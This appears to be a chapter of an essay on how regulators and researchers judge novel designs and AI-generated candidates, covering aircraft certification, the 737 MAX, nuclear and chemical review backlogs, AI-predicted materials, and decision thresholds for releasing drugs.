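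For large passenger aircraft, American and European regulators want each system failure that could destroy the aircraft to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. They got this figure from the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or about one in ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, so they divided that rate by 100.

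Under the rule of three, test flights would have to total three billion hours without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one per billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a change to the design would cast doubt on whether the earlier hours still counted as evidence. Computers can simulate billions of hours much faster, but a simulated aircraft fails only in the ways its programmers thought to include.

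### What certifiers use instead

Certifiers break the problem into parts small enough to test. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps and can land safely with one. If each pump fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, which meets the target. Showing that a pump is this reliable takes 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, which a manufacturer can achieve by running 300 pumps for 1,000 hours each.

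But multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the pumps fail independently. If one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both pumps, such as dirty fluid, the aircraft will lose both about once in ten million hours, which is 100 times too often. Engineers guard against this with design rules, such as keeping duplicate pipes and wires apart so that one piece of debris cannot cut both. Many of these rules come from past accidents, and engineers have learned from years of service with similar aircraft which parts tend to fail together and where cracks start.

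The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows what can happen when there is no service experience with similar machines. Its maker put a section of the cabin through about 16,000 pressure cycles, but an earlier test had overloaded the same section, which made the metal more resistant to fatigue. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after roughly 1,300 and 900 flights. No earlier airliner had regularly flown so high with so much pressure in the cabin, so engineers had no service record from which to learn that the test had overestimated how long the cabin would last.

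An unfamiliar design from an AI system would put certifiers in a similar position. They could still analyse an oddly shaped bracket and load it until it broke, but they would know less about how such brackets crack after 20 years. How much less they know depends on how far the design is from earlier ones, whether a person or a computer drew it. A small improvement by an AI system to an ordinary pump would give a certifier little extra to worry about. Engineers could also tell the system to stay close to proven designs, but they would give up some of the improvement they wanted.

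### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough people to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make many of the checks on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that it would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, but the company that pays them wants to sell it.

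Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

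Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the confusing alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. A committee of the House of Representatives found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Testing the sensor would not have exposed Boeing's mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond.

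Boeing had also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and key people at the FAA did not know. An international panel of regulators concluded that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood the system, they would probably have examined it more closely and might have found the flaw. The FAA had about 45 people overseeing some 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

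After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing changed the software. The second crash came within five months of the first.

Airliners became far safer during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation, so none of this shows that delegation is a bad idea in general. Delegation works badly when the regulator does not learn what is new about a design. In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating certain judgements about critical systems until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The same precaution would make sense if a manufacturer used an AI system to do its delegated checks.

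### Deadlines for nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers cannot rely on an accident-free record either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims for a reactor to suffer serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Demonstrating that directly would take 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident. The world's nuclear power stations have together run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Licensing a new design therefore depends heavily on time-consuming analysis.

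In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set binding deadlines of 18 months for decisions on building and operating a new reactor, and one year for decisions on keeping an old one running. The NRC changed its target schedules to match on the same day, but by December 2026 it had still left the binding deadlines to a future rule. It has also been rewriting much of its rulebook. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reports that the agency was working on 33 new rules at once, when it usually handles three to six a year. The NRC (2026) reported in May that it had finished five of the 27 rules it had planned under the order.

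Even so, reviews have become faster. In September 2026 the agency approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The reactor draws on the design and licensing of an earlier one, and the site already had its own permit, so the reviewers had earlier work to build on.

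Long Mott in Texas was a harder test, because its four reactors use a bed of fuel pebbles cooled by gas, and the NRC had not permitted a gas-cooled reactor of this type for nearly 60 years. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the agency "delivered on the 18-month schedule". The company applied in March 2025 and got its permit in November 2026, more than 19 months later. The NRC measures the time from when it accepts an application as complete, whereas under the president's order the period begins at "the first required step in the regulatory process". The permit covers only construction. The plant needs a separate licence before anyone can put fuel in it, and its owner does not expect it to start up until early in the next decade.

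It is too early to tell whether faster reviews have made any reactor less safe. The NRC has issued only three construction permits for advanced reactors this year, and none of those plants is running. The drug regulator's approvals just before a deadline, however, seem to have led to more safety problems.

Two of the new rules are about experience with similar designs. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), one lets companies support an application with test data from government demonstration reactors if they identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This could save a lot of repeated work, although some demonstrations supply less evidence than others. The Department of Energy had four test reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026, against a goal of three. One of them, Unity, did so at zero power,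 according to the Department of Energy (2026). A zero-power test confirms the basic physics, but it can't show how the fuel and cooling will hold up after years of heat.

The other rule concerns an independent expert committee that advises the NRC on safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. That seems a sensible use of scarce experts, provided someone can reliably recognise what is novel. The 737 MAX is a reason for caution, because its most dangerous feature looked like a small addition to a familiar aircraft.

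### New chemicals and the 90-day limit

A company that wants to make or import a new industrial chemical in the United States must first notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Until 2016, the company could start selling the chemical after 90 days if the agency raised no objection, as *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* describes. Thalidomide almost reached American pharmacies under a similar rule. Since 2016, the EPA has had to decide on each chemical, still within 90 days, though it can extend the deadline to 180.

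The EPA usually doesn't manage this. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog at 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January. At that rate, clearing it would take about 18 years. The EPA receives an average of about 500 notices and applications a year, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, so the backlog is more than a year's intake.

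The American Chemistry Council, an industry group that wants faster reviews, counts only the full notices. In January, 409 of the 446 chemicals under review had waited more than 90 days. Another of its 2026 counts found that 416 of 453 had waited that long, and 307 had waited more than a year. Companies can agree to stop the clock while they gather more data, so the EPA is not responsible for all of this delay. AI has contributed little to the backlog. Congress asked the agency to make a harder decision in the same 90 days, and chemicals could no longer go through just because the agency had not acted. Under the old law they could, which would have hidden the overload. The FDA's 30-day limit for objecting to a drug trial could hide an overload in the same way.

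The evidence on each chemical is often limited. If none of 50 rats develops a tumour in a two-year study, the rule of three shows only that the true rate at that dose is probably below 6 per cent. Toxicologists give animals high doses to make up for the small numbers, and then have to estimate what low doses do to people. For many new chemicals the EPA lacks even this evidence, because the law does not require companies to run toxicity tests before they apply. Reviewers rely instead on what they know about chemicals with a similar structure. They would have less evidence about an AI-designed molecule that resembles nothing on the market.

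In June 2026 the EPA added 13 methods to its list of accepted alternatives to animal tests. These could help fill the gap, but somebody has to check that they predict harm for kinds of chemicals that have no animal or human data.

Slow reviews also keep older chemicals in use. About 60,000 were already on the market when the original law passed in 1976, and they could stay there without this review. If a new solvent is safer than one of them, workers keep breathing the old one while the new one waits for approval. But a few kinds of chemical persist in soil and water for so long that a wrong approval is practically impossible to reverse. It would be reasonable to require less evidence for a substitute like the solvent than for a persistent chemical.

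### Predicted materials and real ones

The EPA gets about 500 submissions a year, whereas a single AI system, Google DeepMind's GNoME, proposed several hundred thousand new materials in 2023. It predicted 2.2 million crystals, of which about 380,000 were theoretically stable, according to the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the paper that introduced GNoME, reports that earlier experiments and calculations had found about 48,000 stable crystals.

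"Stable" here refers to a calculated result. A program calculates a crystal's energy and compares it with that of other compounds the same atoms could form. The crystal counts as stable if no combination of those compounds has a lower energy. The calculation usually assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, and it can be wrong if the list of competing compounds is incomplete. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) applied stricter calculations to 894 supposedly stable materials from another project, and only 109 passed.

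*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) examined a random sample of GNoME's stable crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence of any that were new, credible and useful, though 404 Media reports that they expected the rest to include some striking ones. They also objected to calling a compound a "material" before anyone has shown a use for it. Google DeepMind told reporters that it stood by all its claims, according to Silicon Republic. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since a stable crystal may have no use.

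In 2023 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that tried to make predicted compounds, reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random, whereas the prediction had given each element its own positions. In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that they had meant new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and four that the X-ray data could not confirm, which left 36. A quick check might have caught much of this earlier. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes software that, within a few seconds, found close matches in a database of known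 structures for all 43 A-Lab crystals it examined.

The best recent test is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers picked 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the results with X-rays. Eight formed the predicted crystal or another ordered crystal with the same composition. Three of the eight were already in the literature, and only three were new by the strictest standard.

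| Attempt | Targets | Made, by the team's own count | New compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, as first reported | 58 | 41 | 41 claimed |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The third row is from *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments took three days. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that six of the seven compounds were already known.

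Three new compounds out of 34 is about 9 per cent, but with so few attempts the true rate could be between 2 and 24 per cent. This rate is also a poor guide to GNoME's list, because the 34 came from other databases and had to suit one method of manufacture. Some of the failures might form by a slower method. Another team made 15 of the 16 new compounds it tried in one well-understood family, while a third team working on different compounds made none of 15. Predictions, like aircraft designs, seem most reliable when they are close to what people already know.

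Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three quick computer checks would have cut their 34 targets to 11 without losing any of the eight that formed. They derived the checks from those same 34 results, so the checks will probably do less well on new targets. Even so, a laboratory that could skip two thirds of its failed attempts would make far more materials with the same furnace. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, are right that verifying candidates has become harder than producing them, but part of the remedy is to count fewer of them as discoveries.

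A compound that forms still needs much more testing before it can be used in an aircraft. For critical parts, designers must use a strength that at least 99 per cent of pieces will exceed, with 95 per cent confidence. If they know nothing about how the strength varies, they need to break 299 pieces and use the weakest result, which is the rule of three again. They can test fewer if the strength follows a familiar statistical pattern, but they learn such patterns from similar materials. They must also find out how the material corrodes and cracks over decades of use, and no such data exist for a new alloy.

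## How sure to be before deploying

No amount of testing can make us certain that a new drug or alloy is good, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to deploy it. That decision depends partly on how much harm would come from deploying a bad one and how much from holding back a good one.

### A threshold for release

Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is good. Releasing it brings a benefit *B* if it is good and does harm *H* if it is not, while withholding it brings neither. On average, release is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is positive when:

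*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm would be three times the benefit, one should be more than 75 per cent sure before releasing the candidate. If the benefit would be nine times the harm, as it might be for a fairly safe drug that could stop a fatal disease, just over 10 per cent is enough. The formula already accounts for the loss from withholding something good, because it includes the benefit *B* lost through a wrong rejection as well as the harm *H* done by a wrong approval.

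*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applied this reasoning to doctors who are unsure whether a patient has the disease they want to treat. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* explains that *B* is then the difference treatment makes to a patient with the disease, and *H* is the difference it makes to a patient without it. A doctor can also order a test first, so Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and order the test only if it is between them.

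The same applies to trials. Suppose *H* is three times *B*, and a trial would pass 80 per cent of good candidates and 2.5 per cent of bad ones. If the trial's expense and delay together equal a tenth of *B*, it is worth running when *p* is between 20 and 90 per cent. If they equal three tenths of *B*, the range shrinks to 43–84 per cent. So when trials become scarcer and more expensive, it makes sense to reject more of the least promising candidates untested and to release more of the most promising ones untested.

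### What a successful trial is worth

The 2.5 per cent in that example is half of the usual 5 per cent significance level, because only half of the results that reach significance by chance favour the drug. Suppose 1,000 candidates enter such trials and 100 are good. About 80 good ones succeed, along with about 22 of the 900 bad ones, so a successful candidate is 78 per cent likely to be good. If only ten of the 1,000 are good, eight good ones succeed along with about 25 bad ones, and the figure falls to 24 per cent. With a threshold of 75 per cent, one success would justify release in the first case but not in the second, although the trials were identical.

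Multiplying the odds is a quicker way to do the sum. A success is 32 times as likely for a good candidate as for a bad one (80 divided by 2.5), so it turns odds of 1 to 99 into 32 to 99. A second independent success turns them into 1,024 to 99, or about 91 per cent. *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?* (2023) is more pessimistic about a single trial, finding that 36 per cent of positive results are false when one drug in ten works. A false-positive rate of 5 per cent would produce that figure.

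The FDA has traditionally asked for two trials, "each convincing on its own", according to *True and false positive rates for different criteria of evaluating statistical evidence*. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) compares that rule with two more lenient ones. The table shows what all three rules, and a single ordinary trial, would achieve if every trial were the same size.

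| Rule for approval | Good drugs that pass | Bad drugs that pass | Chance that a passing drug is good, if 1 in 10 were good | The same, if 1 in 100 were good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, significant at 5% | 80% | 2.5% | 78% | 24% |
| Two trials, both significant at 5% | 64% | 0.06% | 99% | 91% |
| One trial, significant at 1% | 59% | 0.5% | 93% | 54% |
| Two trials, either significant at 5% | 96% | 4.9% | 68% | 16% |

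The strict two-trial rule loses more than a third of the good drugs, unless the company runs larger trials. When one drug in ten is good, that seems a lot to lose to raise the share of approved drugs that are good from 78 to 99 per cent. But it is hard to see how a regulator could accept a weaker rule if only one drug in 100 is good.

Two successes are also weaker evidence if the company had some failures. *A simulation study of the strength of evidence* finds that the evidence can favour a drug having no effect even when two trials are significant. With the trials described here, two successes out of five multiply the odds that the drug works by only about nine, and two out of seven would count against it. A regulator therefore needs to know about all the company's trials and whether they share a weakness. If both successful trials relied on the same misleading surrogate endpoint, the second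 adds little evidence.

### Whether AI raises the base rate

AI can lower the share of good candidates among proposed drugs and still raise it among the drugs that reach patients, because screening comes in between. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) describes drug development as a series of filters. Each filter multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by the share of good ones it passes, divided by the share of bad ones it passes. A filter that passes half of the good candidates and a twentieth of the bad ones improves the ratio tenfold. That would offset a tenfold fall in the ratio among the candidates entering the filter, though it would also reject half of the good ones.

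Scannell and Bosley measured the quality of a filter by how well its scores correlate with results in people. They found that when good candidates are rare, raising that correlation by 0.1 can be worth as much as screening 10 or even 100 times as many candidates. This could explain why the cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year as in the early 1980s. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the best laboratory models of disease led to good treatments and so were no longer needed, leaving researchers with diseases that the remaining models predict badly. This last point is a hypothesis, but it is a reason to doubt that more candidates will mean more cures.

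The trial results so far suggest a small improvement at best. AI-designed drugs from small companies do better than others in phase I and about as well in phase II. Roland points out that if AI had only pushed weak drugs through phase I, phase II results should have got worse. So AI has probably raised the share of good drugs in this group. But success rates across the whole industry have not changed, and most of these companies used AI to design molecules for targets that biologists already knew. There is much less evidence on targets that AI proposes itself. Bilodeau mentions one setback, in which Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial.

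Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested research ideas more directly. They recruited 43 experts to carry out ideas assigned at random, some from people and some from a language model. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports the scores. Before anyone did the work, reviewers gave the AI ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ones 4.78, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall score also fell, by 1.98 for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones.

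The study covered only 24 AI ideas, from a model far weaker than the best ones now, so it is a poor guide to the current base rate. The drop in scores matters more here because it shows that experts overrated untested AI ideas more than untested human ones. A funder who used their scores as *p* would have approved too many ideas.

### Why the best of many disappoints

Whoever picks the highest-scoring candidate should expect it to turn out worse than its score, even if the scores are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed why in *The optimizer's curse*. Their example, reproduced in *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, because it tends to be the one with the luckiest error.

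*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for candidates that do differ in quality. Suppose the errors in the scores have variance *V*, and a share *λ* of the variation in scores reflects real differences. The winner then falls short of its score by an average of:

√(*V*(1 − *λ*)) × *m*

Here *m* is the average of the highest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for ten candidates and 3.2 for 1,000. If *V* is 1 and half of the variation is real, the best of ten candidates scores about 2.2 above average, but its true value is only 1.1 above. The best of 1,000 scores 4.6 above average, and its true value is 2.3 above. The wider search finds a better candidate, but it also doubles the gap between the candidate's score and its true value.

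Some drug searches do improve in this way. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared a computer search of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger search had a higher hit rate in the top range of scores and found more potent compounds, though the team had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search.

The formula assumes that errors are random, but many are not. A thorough search will find molecules that score well only because of a flaw in the scoring program, and *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* warns that larger libraries contain more of them.

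*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), for example, used a learned model that predicts an aircraft wing's performance in about a second, whereas a full airflow simulation takes around 30 hours of processor time. One method searched with the fast model and sent its top 32 designs to the full simulation. Only 26 per cent of those simulations gave a usable score at medium lift, 37 per cent at high lift and none at low lift. The fast model had learned only from wings whose simulations had worked, and it often gave high scores to shapes whose simulations failed. When the method used each simulation's result to change what it proposed next, the share of usable scores rose to 77 per cent at both medium and high lift, but only 4 per cent at low lift. When a simulation fails, an engineer has no evidence that the wing would fly, though the failure does not prove that it wouldn't.

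Good average accuracy does not prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a model is accurate on past data, but the treatment it ranks highest has no effect. That treatment lies at the edge of the data, where few past cases could have exposed the error.

The problem also gets worse as the base rate of beneficial changes falls. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a harmful change whose measured effect has a random error about as large as the harm. The change will look beneficial about one time in six, and in those cases the measured benefit will average about half the size of the true harm. If most proposals are harmful, many of the accepted ones will be harmful changes that looked beneficial by chance.

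A fresh test corrects for luck, because a candidate that was lucky the first time is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. But exposing a flaw in the scoring takes a different kind of test. Running the fast model on the same wings again would have given the same results.

### How strict drug approval should be

Trials commonly use the same 2.5 per cent false-positive rate for a cancer that kills within months and for one that patients live with for decades. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which rate would do patients the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) describes the method.

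Montazerhodjat and Lo measured harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, their estimate of the average burden of side effects from medical treatment in the United States. They set the harm of rejecting a good drug at the severity of the disease, based on how many patients it kills and disables. Trials also cause harm, since volunteers may suffer side effects from a useless drug, and every extra volunteer delays a good drug for everybody else. They assumed that each drug had an even chance of working, then chose the trial size and the false-positive rate together to minimise the total expected harm.

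| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate | How sure to be before approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 21% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 37% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is *H*/(*B* + *H*), with *H* set to 0.07 and *B* to the severity. The paper's published version gives 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. By either calculation, the usual standard is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and slightly too lenient for some others.

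The figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumption that a drug has an even chance of working. If the chance is 60 per cent, Montazerhodjat and Lo find that the best false-positive rate is 51.2 per cent, so more than half of useless drugs would pass. Their equations give a best rate of about 4 per cent if the chance is 10 per cent. If it is 1 per cent, the best rate is about 1.4 per cent, which is stricter than the present standard. An even chance is a reasonable assumption for drugs entering phase III, more than half of which succeed by Teslo's figures. It would be a bad assumption for large numbers of AI-designed drugs that had gone through less testing.

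The analysis also seems to overstate *B*. It counts the whole burden of the disease as the loss from rejecting a good drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone, but it assumes a small effect of an eighth of a standard deviation. If the drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best rate under the same equations would be between 3 and 4 per cent. The analysis also uses the same *H* for a mild pill as for a toxic chemotherapy, though researchers could replace it with estimates from earlier trials.

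None of this undermines the method, because anyone who dislikes an assumption can change it and see how the result changes. That is harder with a fixed threshold that nobody has to justify. Montazerhodjat and Lo propose that a panel of patients advise on the costs, with FDA officials making the final decision. Patients differ, and according to *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design*, those with a fast-moving disease and no good treatment may accept more uncertainty in return for earlier access, while those who already have a treatment may prefer to wait.

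The FDA has issued draft guidance on analysing drug trials with Bayesian methods, which combine new results with a prior estimate. According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the guidance treats that estimate as information from before the study rather than opinion. That would let a company count earlier evidence. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) criticises the guidance's first suggestion for designing such a trial, which is to calibrate it to a false-positive rate. A trial designed that way would use the prior, but its standard of evidence would not depend on the severity of the disease.

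### The costs of delay and of haste

Suppose a new drug would either save 5,000 lives a year or kill 2,000 people a year for two years before anyone withdrew it. The drug is 80 per cent likely to be good, and an extra two-year trial would settle the matter. On average, waiting for the trial would lose 8,000 lives and save 800. Requiring it would be a bad decision, but the regulator might never hear about it, because relatives of people who die waiting seldom know that anything could have saved them, whereas relatives of people killed by a bad drug can often name the drug.

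Occasionally the harm from waiting is visible. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of AZT, an early AIDS drug, after 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on the drug. While the trial ran, everyone with advanced AIDS outside it also went without the drug.

Now suppose that the drug in the first example is only 10 per cent likely to be good. Waiting then causes an average of 1,000 deaths and prevents 3,600. People who stress the harm of delay usually have a good drug in mind, while those who stress caution are thinking of a bad one, so much of their dispute is about *p*.

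Primack and Rychlewski report a broader version of the argument, in which AI advocates say that slowing the most advanced AI would delay life-saving medicines. It might, but the review they describe calls AI's effect on medicine so far "disappointingly limited". The argument that delay kills people is strong for a particular drug with good trial results, but much more speculative for AI in general, because most of its drugs have not got past phase II.

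Releasing a treatment too early can also stop people from finding out whether it works. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of women with breast cancer had very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow or blood cells. The treatment was harsh and killed some of them, but early results looked excellent, partly because doctors had chosen healthier patients. Women could get the treatment without joining a trial, so few wanted to join one and risk being assigned the ordinary treatment, and the trials took years to fill. When results came in 1999, most showed no improvement in survival.

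A lenient standard also changes what companies submit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) works out when a company could expect to profit from testing a placebo, and puts the cost of phase III at $50 million. If approval takes one trial with a 2.5 per cent false-positive rate, testing a placebo is profitable when approval is worth more than $2 billion. At the 27.9 per cent rate suggested for pancreatic cancer, the threshold falls to about $180 million. The same calculation applies to drugs that companies privately doubt. Submitting those drugs would lower the base rate of effective drugs, which calls for a stricter standard. AI makes this worse by making doubtful candidates cheap to produce, which leaves the cost of the trial as the main deterrent.

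Strict standards also keep out some good drugs. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) estimates that the usual 5 per cent level is about right for a drug with the median revenue in its category, but that it may deter companies from pursuing effective drugs that would earn less. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* likewise suggests looser standards for less lucrative drugs. This can conflict with the analysis of disease severity, because cancer drugs treat deadly diseases and can also earn billions. A lower standard seems easiest to defend for deadly diseases with few patients and little money to be made, because both arguments support it there.

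### Where the formula strains

**Harm to people who did not agree to it.** The formula adds up benefits and harms regardless of who gets them. A man with scarred lungs can accept a drug's risk to his liver in the hope of breathing better. People who live downstream of a chemical plant bear the risk of a new solvent and may get none of the benefit. One could give harm to bystanders more weight. If *H* equals *B*, the threshold is 50 per cent, and weighting the harm tenfold raises it to 91 per cent. Some people would say no weight is high enough, because nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their permission. Taken literally, that would rule out aircraft, because a crash can kill people on the ground who never agreed to the risk. Withholding a vaccine also harms people who never agreed to wait, so the objection does not always favour caution.

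**Irreversible harm.** Suppose a good solvent brings one unit of benefit a year for 50 years, and a bad one does three units of harm a year. If nobody can remove a bad solvent from the soil, the harm also lasts 50 years, and deployment is worthwhile only if the chance that the solvent is good is above 75 per cent. If regulators would notice the damage and end it within two years, the harm falls from 150 units to six and the threshold falls to 11 per cent. This is much of the reason to release things gradually and learn from the results.

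The formula also compares releasing the solvent now with never releasing it. If one more year of study would settle whether the solvent is safe, waiting would lose only a year of benefit from a safe one. It would then be better to wait unless we were already more than 99 per cent sure that it was safe. For the solvent that regulators could remove, the threshold is 86 per cent.

**Unknown harm.** With a truly new technology, perhaps nobody knows *H* to within a factor of 100. If *H* could be anything from *B* to 99 times *B*, the threshold could be anything from 50 to 99 per cent. Sometimes experts can put odds on the possibilities. If there is a 95 per cent chance that *H* equals *B* and a 5 per cent chance that it is 99 times *B*, the average is 5.9 times *B*, most of it from the unlikely case, and the threshold is 86 per cent.

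Without even rough odds, it seems more useful to spend some of the testing budget on *H* itself than to plan for the worst. By the rule of three, even a trial of 300 people with no serious injuries would rule out many of the worst estimates of *H*. Planning for the worst can forbid both releasing something and withholding it, because one can imagine a catastrophe from releasing almost anything, and often from withholding it too.

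### When a technology works and is still dangerous

In 2022 researchers at a small American company reported telling their drug-design software to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The probability that such a weapon works as designed can be close to one, and further testing would only make it more dangerous. So *p* has to mean the probability that releasing something is good for the world, which no laboratory test can measure.

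How much harm such a technology does often depends on what else exists at the time. A recipe for a virus, for example, is less dangerous once there is a vaccine. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, therefore proposes changing the order in which technologies arrive so that some can reduce the risks of others. This usually means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described in his book *Superintelligence*. The paper's precedent is low-emission energy, which governments have advanced faster than the market would have because it can replace fuels that damage the climate.

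Suppose publishing a new method for altering viruses creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until there is a vaccine that works against most viruses, which is ten years away. Publishing now creates a total risk of nearly 10 per cent. Holding the method back for five years roughly halves that risk. Getting the vaccine five years sooner does the same, without making doctors wait for any benefits of the method.

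The two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart in advance. A system that designs vaccines may also be able to design viruses, and a model of how a virus enters cells helps with both. Slowing a technology down is harder still, because a laboratory achieves little by holding back a result if another publishes it a month later. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and can sometimes change its timing, and that research funders and regulators are among those who could try. Funding defences looks more promising than slowing a technology down, because it can work even when other laboratories refuse to wait, and it still produces something useful, such as a vaccine, if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

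## Choosing what to check first

The threshold for release helps people decide what to do with a candidate after they have gathered evidence about it. When there are more candidates than people can check, they also need triage, a rule for deciding which candidates to check first, later or not at all.

### One queue, four orders

Suppose a team has four candidates to check, listed below in the order they arrived. Benefits and harms are in the same unit, say thousands of years of healthy life. Like the trials described earlier, the check passes 80 per cent of good candidates and 2.5 per cent of bad ones. Repeating it would give the same result.

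| Candidate | Chance it is good | Benefit if good | Harm if bad | Weeks to check | Value of the check | Value per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhesive | 80% | 10 | 30 | 5 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Drug | 50% | 100 | 150 | 20 | 38.1 | 1.9 |
| Sensor | 50% | 20 | 40 | 2 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Pesticide | 10% | 200 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The value of a check, or value of information, is how much it improves the decision on average. Without a check, nobody should release the drug, because its average benefit (50) is smaller than its average harm (75). If the team checks the drug and releases it only if it passes, good drugs would bring an average benefit of 40 and bad drugs that passed would reduce this by about 2, so the check is worth about 38. The adhesive is promising enough to release unchecked, so its check is useful only for stopping bad adhesives.

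Four common rules put these candidates in four different orders:

| Rule | Order |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | Adhesive, drug, sensor, pesticide |
| Highest expected benefit (chance × benefit) | Drug, pesticide, sensor, adhesive |
| Greatest value of information per week | Sensor, drug, adhesive |
| Greatest potential harm | Pesticide, drug, sensor, adhesive |

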